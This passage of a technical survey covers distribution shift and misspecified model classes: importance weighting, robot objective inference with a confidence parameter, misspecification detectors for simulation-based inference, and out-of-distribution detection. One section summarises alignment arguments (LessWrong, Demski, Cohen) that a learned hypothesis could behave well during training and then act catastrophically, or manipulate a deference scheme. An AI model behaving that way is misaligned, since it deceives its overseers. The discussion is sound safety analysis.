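Later work from Hendry's own group gives misspecification a larger role. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, show that forecasts can fail without any new shift if the model misrepresents a past one. They fitted a simple model to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns. The model fitted those two years very poorly but forecast the next eighteen months well. Adding seven terms to capture the sudden falls and recoveries made it fit the past closely but forecast badly. One possible reason is that the added terms allowed for jumps in the level of GDP but not for changes in how each month's GDP depended on the previous month's.

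Defenders of the view can reply that they assume stationarity only to identify which fault causes a sudden deterioration. They recommend robust devices because they expect the world to change. They can also point out that in a stable world, a wrong model's past errors reliably predict its future ones. The hospital could compare predictions with outcomes separately for patients with the immune disorder, find that the model understates their risk, and send those cases to a doctor. After a shift, the hospital could not rely on such a study of old records.

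This is a good reply if the hospital has recorded who has the disorder. Otherwise, the hospital can't calculate a separate error rate for those patients, and the model's overall performance will give it no reason to look for one.

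## The view that a rich enough model class removes the problem

When the inputs moved from [0, 1] to [1, 2], the line's predictions became useless while the quadratic's stayed good. Only the hypothesis class differed between the two cases, which suggests that shifts in the inputs should stop mattering if the class is rich enough to contain the truth. Statisticians have proved a version of this. A more philosophical version holds that even a change in how the outcome depends on the input counts as a shift only for a learner that assumed this relation was fixed.

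### Why a correct model can ignore a change in the inputs

Statisticians often fit models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how this method performs when the training inputs and later inputs have different distributions. He showed that, with plenty of data, ordinary maximum likelihood remains the best choice if the model class contains the truth. If it doesn't, the method finds the best parameters for the training inputs, but different parameters may be better for the later inputs.

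Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation. Take any single input x, and write p* for the true distribution of outcomes and p_θ for the model's. Then

E[log p*(y | x)] − E[log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so no model can have a lower expected loss at x than the truth. If one parameter setting reproduces the truth at every x, it is the best at every x, and so the best on average, however common each input is.

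A wrong class has no such setting. A line that fits a curve closely in one place fits it poorly in another, so the best line depends on which inputs are common. For the curve y = x², the best line is x − 1/6 on [0, 1] and 3x − 13/6 on [1, 2], while the best quadratic is x² on both intervals.

### Weighting the training data

Shimodaira's correction for a wrong model is to give each training example a weight and maximise

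Σ w(xᵢ) log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; β), with w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

An example gets a weight of ten if its input is ten times as common in use as in training. The average weighted loss on the training data is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the new inputs.

Suppose nine-tenths of the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and one-tenth evenly over [1, 2], but the model will only be used on inputs from [1, 2]. The weights are then 0 for the first group and 10 for the second. With 1,000 training examples and noise of variance 1, the squared errors on the new inputs, excluding the noise, are roughly as follows.

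| Model | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| line | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| quadratic | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The ordinary line mostly follows the curve on [0, 1], where most of the data lie, and weighting corrects this bias. The quadratic has no such bias, so weighting only discards the 900 examples from [0, 1]. Those examples also carried information about the quadratic's coefficients, so the quadratic's error nearly triples. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommends something between no weighting and full weighting, and gives a criterion for choosing the weights.

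Weighting can't correct the line in case D because there are no training inputs in [1, 2] to give more weight to. Even when the ranges overlap, weighting requires an estimate of the ratio of the two densities. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that estimating each density separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, particularly with many input variables, and propose estimating the ratio directly.

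### The best possible fit can still be poor

Shimodaira's proof assumed unlimited data and compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. A cleverer method might have done better, or the result might have failed for small samples. Ge and colleagues addressed both possibilities for well-specified classes. They prove that, once the sample is large enough, the excess risk of ordinary maximum likelihood is at most about

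Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training examples. The matrix I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters matters on the new inputs. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. They also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when methods are judged by their worst case over a range of possible truths. For misspecified classes, they show that weighted likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded.

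This strongly supports the view, but even the best possible method may predict badly. In case A, where all the training inputs lie in [0, 1], the trace for the quadratic is 3 if the new inputs also lie in [0, 1] and 255 if they lie in [1, 2]. With 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the squared error rises from 0.003 to about 0.26. The quadratic needs 85 times as much data to predict as well on [1, 2] as on [0, 1].

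Making the class richer than necessary can greatly increase the error on the new range. The cubics include x², so they are also well specified, but their trace on [1, 2] is 5,884. With the same 1,000 examples, a cubic would have a squared error of about 5.9 there, compared with 1.35 for the line, which is wrong but has fewer coefficients to estimate. On familiar inputs the cubic would have the lower error, 0.004 against the line's 0.008. The cubic would need about 4,400 examples to match the line on the new range.

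Sugiyama and colleagues made the same objection to critics who thought that a complex enough model made weighting unnecessary. They replied that models that are too complex have "huge variance", so in practice one needs a model that is complex enough but no more. People usually choose one by testing candidates on held-out training data, but under covariate shift that comparison is biased because it measures accuracy on the old input distribution.

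Ge and colleagues justify assuming a well-specified class by pointing to the expressiveness of modern networks. But their guarantee requires a minimum sample size that depends on the number of parameters, so it doesn't automatically extend to networks with billions of parameters.

### How wrong the class is, and where

Few real hypothesis classes contain the exact truth, so it matters how large the misfit is. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, illustrate this with straight-line models and inputs between −1.5 and 2.5:

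- The truth is a cubic curve. No line fits it over the whole interval, but one fits reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5. If the training inputs cover the interval and the later ones fall in the middle, weighting could help a great deal.
- The truth is a gentle curve that never strays further than a small distance ε from the best line. No shift within the interval can do much harm, so weighting has little to offer.
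- The truth is a straight line except at one point, which might represent a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. The line remains a good model unless such patients become common.

Wen and colleagues also give a way to check, before any shift occurs, whether weighting could help. An imaginary adversary reweights the training data to make the model's loss as high as possible. The user limits the adversary to plausible shifts, such as a different mix of ages or sexes. If a model trained against this adversary has a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary model, no single model in the class is best under all of those shifts.

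They took the idea from a test for misspecification that the econometrician Halbert White published in 1981. White's test reweights the data and checks whether the estimates move by more than chance would explain. In case C, the best line has a slope of 1/2 on the lower half of [0, 1] and 3/2 on the upper half, while the best quadratic is the same on both. With enough data, the test would therefore detect the line's misfit, which no monitor for change could do. But it can only find a misfit where there are training inputs, so a class that fits well throughout the training range could pass and still fail beyond it.

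### Flexible models can be wrong too

Many of the studies that found that flexible models don't need weighting assumed that the class contained the truth. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*. They analysed kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a measure of similarity between inputs and penalises complicated functions. Depending on the measure, the method can behave like a simple linear model, a very large neural network, or a model whose complexity grows with the data.

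As the data accumulate, the method provably converges to the function in its class that best approximates the true function. The weights determine which function that is. Ordinary training finds the best approximation for the training inputs, and correct weighting finds the best one for the new inputs. The two are the same if the class contains the true function, but even a very flexible class may not contain it. For instance, a class of smooth functions doesn't contain a function with a sudden jump, such as a benefit that stops at a fixed income.

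The result also helps explain why very large models often cope better with shifts. A larger class can usually approximate the truth more closely, so the best approximations for different inputs are closer together. This supports a weaker version of the view, that a richer model class reduces the problem without removing it.

Weighting may have little effect on a large network. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the categories. Weighting makes errors on some training examples count more than errors on others, and a network that fits every example has no errors to weight.

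### Shift as a failed assumption

All of these results concern covariate shift. In case B the curve itself rises by 1, so no function of x alone can be right both before and after the rise. But a designer could add time as an input and include a switch like Clements and Hendry's, so that one unchanging rule covers both periods.

LessWrong's *Distributional Shifts*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, applies this reasoning to learning in general. Many learning theorists assume that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and describe violations of this assumption as shifts. Solomonoff induction does not make this assumption. It is an idealised Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are computer programs, with higher prior probability for shorter programs. Some of these programs describe worlds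 that change over time, so according to the entry it is "not strictly meaningful" to speak of distributional shifts for this learner.

The conclusion depends on what "shift" means. By Hinder and colleagues' definition, the data in case B drift regardless of what the learner assumes. Even if the learner's model class includes the rise, the learner can still fail to predict it, because before the rise, programs with and without it fit the data equally well, and the shorter program without it will usually be more probable.

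In Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq proves that if the shortest program that generates the outcomes is K bits long, such a learner's expected total loss exceeds the unavoidable loss from noise by at most about K bits. The proof requires no assumptions about how the inputs arise, so the bound holds under any shift in them. Bushnaq proves a similar bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks, but it is useful only if some setting of the weights predicts well on all the inputs that might occur.

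Both bounds limit the total loss but not when it occurs. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of loss, so a limit of 100 bits allows ten such mistakes, possibly all in the week after a change. That may be acceptable for a forecaster who can recover, but where one mistake can't be undone, the system still needs some way to detect when it should ask for help.

The LessWrong entry warns that dropping the IID assumption does not remove the underlying danger. A hypothesis could give good answers throughout training, when mistakes are harmless, and a disastrous one later. Abram Demski had already made a closely related argument in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He points out that a learner that is accurate on average can still make rare, catastrophic errors, especially if something selects when they occur.

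Demski also examines a proposal for combining a rich class with deference. The learner keeps, say, its 100 most probable hypotheses, acts when they agree and asks for feedback when they don't. If one of the 100 is harmless and always right, a harmful hypothesis can't control the output by itself, although it can trigger questions at bad moments. Demski rejects the assumption that one hypothesis will always be right, because "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers". Even a learner that only had to imitate one person would need an enormous number of hypotheses to include an exact copy of that person's brain.

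Michael Cohen, who had published a version of the proposal, replied that the list only needs a good harmless hypothesis that the harmful ones don't greatly outweigh, and that this hypothesis doesn't have to be perfect. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the assumption that the class contains the truth and assumes only that it contains something close enough. Any practical learner has to make the same concession, since Solomonoff induction is uncomputable.

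### Rich in functions, poor in inputs

A similar appeal to richness appears in a dispute about uncertainty. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if one knew p(y | x) exactly. To estimate both, engineers often train a set of separate models, called an ensemble. They treat the noise each model predicts as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty. This fails when the model class is misspecified. For example, straight lines fitted to plenty of data from a curve agree almost perfectly, so the method counts their structural bias as aleatoric uncertainty.

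Some researchers regard this as a serious clash between definitions. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) respond in *JUCAL* that the inconsistency "vanishes when sufficiently expressive models are chosen". They cite the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough neural networks can approximate any reasonable function on a closed and bounded range of inputs.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that a network trained on one range will be right on another. In a toy example by Heiss and colleagues, the members of an ensemble learned the true probabilities quite precisely on inputs between −7 and 7, where data were plentiful. Beyond that range the members disagreed more, but not enough to keep the ensemble from being overconfident. Heiss and colleagues also note that in ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, the internal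 scores continue in nearly straight lines far from the training data, so the predicted probabilities there tend towards 0 or 1. These extreme probabilities result from the architecture and aren't evidence that the answer is certain.

A model class can also contain every function of its inputs but lack an input that matters. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and area often have different outcomes, and location explains much of the difference. Adding location as an input would help, but a larger network or more sales records would not.

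The hospital that never recorded its patients' immune disorder is in the same position. A risk of 7.5% is correct given the variables the hospital has, so the model class is well specified and a richer one would return the same figure. If the disorder became more common, the correct figure would rise, which would look like concept shift to the hospital.

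## The view that a wrong model class needs its own detector

A household robot can lack an input in the same way as the hospital. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from people. Her push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot learns to work closer to it, which she didn't want.

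Keeping track of uncertainty would not prevent this mistake. Bobu and colleagues object that a Bayesian robot treats every push as evidence about which of its hypotheses is correct, and never tests whether any of them is correct. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so when every hypothesis fits badly, the least bad one still gains probability. Bobu and colleagues propose a separate measure of how well the whole class explains the person's pushes.

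### Inferring the objective and the confidence together

The robot represents an objective as a cost C_θ, which is a weighted sum of features of its path, such as speed or height above the table. Each set of weights θ is one hypothesis about what the person wants. The robot assumes that people tend to choose low-cost actions but sometimes make mistakes, so it gives an action u the probability

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(u′))

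The sum runs over every action the person could have taken. If β is 0, all actions are equally probable regardless of cost. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the action with the lowest cost.

Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot infer β together with θ, and call β the robot's situational confidence. If the person's actions score well under some θ, the robot infers a high β for that θ. If they score poorly under every θ, the best available explanation is that the person acts almost at random, so β is low for every θ. The robot issues a warning when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The weights in θ must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving β would give the same probabilities.

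The response to a flag depends on the setting. A robot that shares a task with a person might stop and ask what she means, while a robot that only receives occasional corrections might ignore a correction it can't explain.

### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot watches a person carry a cup of coffee to a table. It considers only two hypotheses, that she wants the cup low over the table or that she wants it far from a laptop. There are three possible paths, with these costs:

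| Path | Cost if she cares about the table | Cost if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| away from her body | 1 | 0.8 |

She takes the third path to keep coffee off her clothes. If β is fixed at 3, this path has a probability of 4.5% under the table hypothesis and 8.0% under the laptop hypothesis. Both hypotheses explain her choice poorly, but the laptop hypothesis makes it about 1.76 times as likely. After ten such demonstrations, the robot gives odds of about 280 to 1 that she cares about the laptop. If it asked for help only when it was unsure which hypothesis was right, it would no longer ask.

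Now β can be either 0 or 3, and all four combinations of θ and β start out equally probable. At β = 0 each path has a probability of one third, which is higher than the 4.5% or 8.0% that the demonstrated path has at β = 3. After one demonstration the robot gives β = 0 a probability of 84%, and after ten it is practically certain that β = 0. At β = 0 the two objectives remain equally probable, so the robot has learned nothing false about the laptop. If she had carried the cup low over the table three times instead, the robot would have put 91% on the table hypothesis with β = 3.

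Bobu and colleagues worked through a larger version, with features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. They allowed 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. A computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible led to the right weights and the highest β. A person's less exact attempt also led to the right weights, but with a somewhat lower β. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

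### Demonstrations from twelve people

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm with seven joints as it held a cup of coffee. Each person moved the arm from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot always had the same three features, but the instructions varied.

When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every objective, as it should have been. But when they followed the same instruction from a different starting position, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A robot that relied on β would have missed this failure and not asked for help.

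The opposite mistake is also possible. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's feature favoured lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the robot identified the correct objective with a reasonably high β.

### Corrections during a task

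A robot that learns from pushes while it moves has too little time to infer θ and β jointly. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, by comparing the effort of a push with the smallest effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. In the notation of the 2020 paper, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the most efficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. A sideways push that happens to lower the arm is an inefficient way to lower it, so β̂ is small. The person probably meant something else, so the robot learns less from that push. In recordings of single corrections by 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

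The main user study, which appears in both papers, involved 12 people who had never used the robot. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. Each person tried two versions of the robot in random order, one that learned fully from every push and one that used β̂.

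When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the version with β̂ produced paths significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two versions did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with β̂ (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. The study didn't test a robot that stops and asks, so it doesn't show how well β would work as a trigger for deference.

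### Misfit that passes for noise

A low β can result from a missing objective or from a wrong model of how people choose actions, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. For example, a person with a tremor might produce a low β even if the robot had every feature she cared about.

A more serious limitation, in their view, is that a wrong class may explain the person's behavior fairly well, and the robot then treats the misfit as slight noise. The example of the curve and the line shows how easily this happens. If the loss is half the squared error, β is one over the variance of the noise. When that variance is 1, the line's structural bias of 1/180 in case C lowers the estimate of β from 1 to 0.994, which nobody would notice. When the variance is 0.001, the same bias lowers the estimate from 1,000 to about 153, and anyone who knows how noisy the data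 should be would notice the misfit.

The richer classes discussed earlier leave less misfit, but what remains is harder to detect, because some combination of features will usually fit any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to require many varied demonstrations, since each might fit some hypothesis even when no hypothesis fits them all.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a step in which the robot works out which features the demonstrations have covered too thinly, describes them in ordinary language and requests demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's objectives significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. However, the robot can name a feature only if it already represents that feature, so the method resolves ambiguity within the hypothesis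 class and would not discover an objective outside it.

### Training data that come from the model

To interpret β, a designer needs to know how people behave when the robot's hypothesis class does explain them. Bobu and colleagues had to record people with known aims to find this out. In simulation-based inference, the baseline comes from the model itself, which can generate as much data as needed.

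An epidemiologist, for example, might draw an infection rate from a prior distribution, simulate an epidemic with that rate and record the daily case counts. After many repetitions, a neural network learns to estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over infection rates, from case counts. All the network's training data come from the model, so a test for distribution shift is also a test for misspecification. In case C, with enough data, comparing the records with points simulated from the line would reveal the curve.

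Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, call a mismatch between simulated and real data a simulation gap. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train one network to compress each simulated data set into a few summary numbers, and another to turn the summaries into a posterior. A penalty during training pushes the summaries toward a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
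2. Pass the real data through the first network.
3. Measure how far the real summaries are from the simulated ones.
4. Repeat the measurement on many simulated batches of the same size as the real one. Raise an alarm if the real distance is larger than 95% of these.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be summaries of simulated data, and b and b′ summaries of real data. Then

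MMD² = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)]

The function κ, called a kernel, measures how similar two points are. The MMD is large when points within each group resemble one another more than they resemble points in the other group. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a single summary and the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), shifting the bell curve by 1 gives an MMD² of 0.18, and shifting it by 3 gives 0.90.

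### Why a wrong posterior can look legitimate

A network returns a posterior for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the posterior for an unfamiliar input can look legitimate, so checks based on it are unreliable. One common check of this kind simulates new data from the posterior and compares them with the real data.

Even an exactly calculated posterior can be misleading. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that as data accumulate, the standard posterior of a wrong model concentrates on a single "least bad" parameter. The posterior then looks precise because it leaves out structural bias.

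*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with neural networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower standard method, returns the posterior implied by the assumed model if it converges. A network facing a simulation gap may return something other than that posterior. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a rare Category 5 storm, for which a network might confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge.

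### How well the detector worked

Schmitt and colleagues tested the detector on a model of how quickly people make simple choices. They replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses caused by wandering attention, or a mixture of the two. They compared the network's posterior with one from MCMC. Both columns below are distances measured by MMD.

| Contamination | Network's posterior from MCMC posterior | Observed summaries from simulated ones |
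|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The detector's score rises with the network's error. But this error is the distance from the posterior that the wrong model implies, so the experiment does not measure how far that posterior is from the truth.

In another experiment, the network learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. Its score rose from 0.02 on those digits to between 3.5 and 5.7 on the digits 5 to 9, and its typical error grew roughly seven to nine times as large. Among the new digits, the 9s had the highest score but the lowest error. The score was therefore good for detecting unfamiliar images but didn't rank the errors precisely.

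The researchers also examined a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. When they simulated epidemics without one of the model's stages of infection, the test detected the difference 63% of the time from a single series of case counts, and almost always from five. They then applied the test to the real data from March and April 2020. It raised no alarm, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because they had only one real series, and with one series the test would have missed the simulated fault more than a third of the time.

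### What the summaries leave out

The detector can only find a gap that changes the summaries. Suppose a model assumes that two measurements of the same quantity each have a variance of 2. To estimate the quantity, the network needs only their average, whose variance is 1. If the real variances are 1 and 3, the model is wrong, but the average still has a variance of 1 and the detector finds nothing.

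In an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues with two unknown means, a network with two summaries missed errors in the assumed noise, while one with four detected them. But the errors distorted the four-summary network's posteriors more. The two-summary network missed the errors partly because its summaries left out the aspects of the data they affected, so the errors did it little harm. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in cosmology, where richer summaries can give more precise estimates and reveal more misfit but are less robust to it.

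Several newer detectors don't need specially trained summaries. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests estimating the probability density of the simulated data and checking whether the real data have an exceptionally low density. Researchers can do this before training any network to infer parameters. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, turn the idea into a formal test. Their p-value is the share of simulated data sets with a lower estimated density than the real one. They warn that it is not the probability that the model is wrong. If the test suggests a poor fit, researchers can look for a better model by using the density estimates to compare rivals, as Chatha, Bu and Zelner did with theories of reinfection in a historic influenza epidemic.

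*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) uses disagreement between networks instead. Training networks on the same simulations does not constrain them to agree on data outside those simulations, so strong disagreement suggests that the real data lie outside what the simulator produces. The signal is clearest when the networks agree closely on simulated data. However, *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* points out that a wrong simulator can also produce errors that stay within the range of the simulated data. It also notes that a single observation provides little information about the size of the gap between the simulator and reality.

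### A wrong simulator or a changed world

An alarm from Schmitt and colleagues' test doesn't show whether the simulator or the prior is wrong. Their definition of misspecification compares real data with everything the model generates, which depends on both. If an epidemic spreads faster than the prior allowed for, the simulator may still correctly describe how infections lead to case counts. This is label shift, with the infection rate as the outcome. A wrong simulator, by contrast, produces the wrong case counts for a given rate.

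Both faults can have the same effect on the data. Suppose a simulator draws each patient's true value from a bell curve with variance 1 and adds measurement noise with variance 1, so the measurements have a variance of 2. If the real measurements follow a bell curve with variance 3, the patients' true values may vary more than they do under the simulator's prior, or the real instrument may be noisier than the simulated one. With one measurement per patient, these two explanations can't be distinguished by any test on the measurements.

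This difference affects which repairs work. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn to make the summaries of real and simulated data look alike. This helped when the real data contained noise that the simulator lacked, because the network learned to ignore the noise. It could fail when the prior was wrong, because the network then discarded information that could have corrected the prior.

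## What warnings from inputs and model uncertainty detect

A hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient develops sepsis, but it has to decide at once whether to trust the model's prediction. Until the outcome is known, any warning must come from the inputs or from what the model computes from them. These warnings don't detect the rise of the curve in case B, but they can respond to new inputs, a change in how common each outcome is and, less often, a hypothesis class that never contained the truth.

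### Tests that compare batches of inputs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to test whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works on a single variable. For each value, it calculates the share of each sample that lies below that value, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. This difference reaches its maximum of 1 in both the harmless case A and the harmful case D, because every training input lies below 1 and every new input lies above 1. In cases B and C, the difference is close to zero.

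The test can detect smaller shifts when it has more data. Suppose the inputs move from [0, 1] to [0.05, 1.05], so that the largest difference is 0.05. With 100 inputs in each sample, an alarm at the usual 5% level requires a difference of about 0.19, so the test will probably miss the shift. With 10,000 in each, an alarm requires a difference of only 0.019, so the test will almost certainly detect the shift, even though the line's squared error rises only from 0.0056 to 0.0064.

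With several variables, an engineer can test each one separately and divide the permitted rate of false alarms among the tests. Separate tests miss changes in how the variables relate to one another, such as when two variables that used to be independent start to rise and fall together. The maximum mean discrepancy compares all the variables at once. An engineer can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measure its accuracy on inputs held back from training. If it is right on more than about 53% of 1,000 such inputs, half of them old and half new, the result is unlikely to be luck.

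The classifier also shows which inputs look least like the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label those inputs and checking the deployed model's predictions against those labels to find out whether the shift is harmful. This is sensible, but it requires collecting some outcomes.

Photographs contain too many numbers for these tests to work well, so Rabanser and colleagues first compressed them. Compression can hide a shift, because different images may have the same compressed form. The researchers consider this unlikely unless someone is trying to deceive the system. They tested shifts including added noise, adversarial attacks and missing categories. The most successful method used the deployed classifier's output probabilities as the compressed form.

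### Distance in a network's features

A test on a batch can't tell a doctor whether to trust the prediction for one patient. For single inputs, engineers often measure distance in a network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes before the final layer chooses a category. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

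Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average of these lists over the training inputs in category c, and Σ is the covariance of the features within categories. The formula gives more weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary little. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the distance in the first direction but only 1 in the second.

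In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that a classifier learns features that distinguish its own categories, and its training doesn't require it to learn any others. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features it computed for the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for the cats, because few of the differences between dogs and cats help to tell cats from trucks.

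They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. For the dogs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537.

Li and colleagues tested how much a better formula for distance could help. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images. For each pairing they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples in advance. On the harder collections even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images.

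Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated a given collection from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on the others. So an engineer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect before choosing which combinations to keep.

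Larger networks learn more features, which helps, but improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues tested networks up to ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on images from across the internet. On the hardest collection, ViT-G/14's oracle error was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every network size. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, more accurate networks generally detected unfamiliar images better, but some of the best results came from networks whose early training had included the supposedly unfamiliar categories.

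Adding an "anything else" category has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Engineers can also model the familiar inputs directly and flag any input with a low probability density. Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density can make a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct density for familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally suspicious, and the AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong density centred far below zero makes larger numbers more suspicious. The shift happens to be upward, so the wrong density gives the highest possible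 AUROC, about 0.92.

### Low confidence

A classifier's final layer gives each category a score, and the softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k)

The simplest warning is a low top probability, but that probability depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 1 give the leading category a probability of 98%, and so do scores of −1 and −5. A model can therefore make a confident prediction for an input that matches one category badly and the other even worse. Li and colleagues found this with a network trained on cars and trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as real trucks.

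The problem was also common in larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

Low confidence can also be appropriate for a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The classifier's confidence on these photographs was so low that the AUROC for separating them from images of unknown categories was only about 0.6. Deferring on such a photograph may be reasonable if the user needs exactly one label, but concluding that it came from a new distribution would be wrong.

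A hypothesis class that is too simple can lower confidence without any change in the data. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. A model that gives each symptom a score and adds the scores can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, although the symptoms determine who has the disease. Misspecification causes the low confidence here, but the model would also predict 50% if the disease affected half of patients at random.

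### New styles and new categories

Collections of unfamiliar images often differ from the training images in style or source as well as in content, so a detector can succeed by responding to style or source instead of content. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built a collection that separates content from these other differences. It contains 31,807 images from 637 categories outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The images all come from the larger collection that ImageNet was drawn from, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD as their hardest collection.

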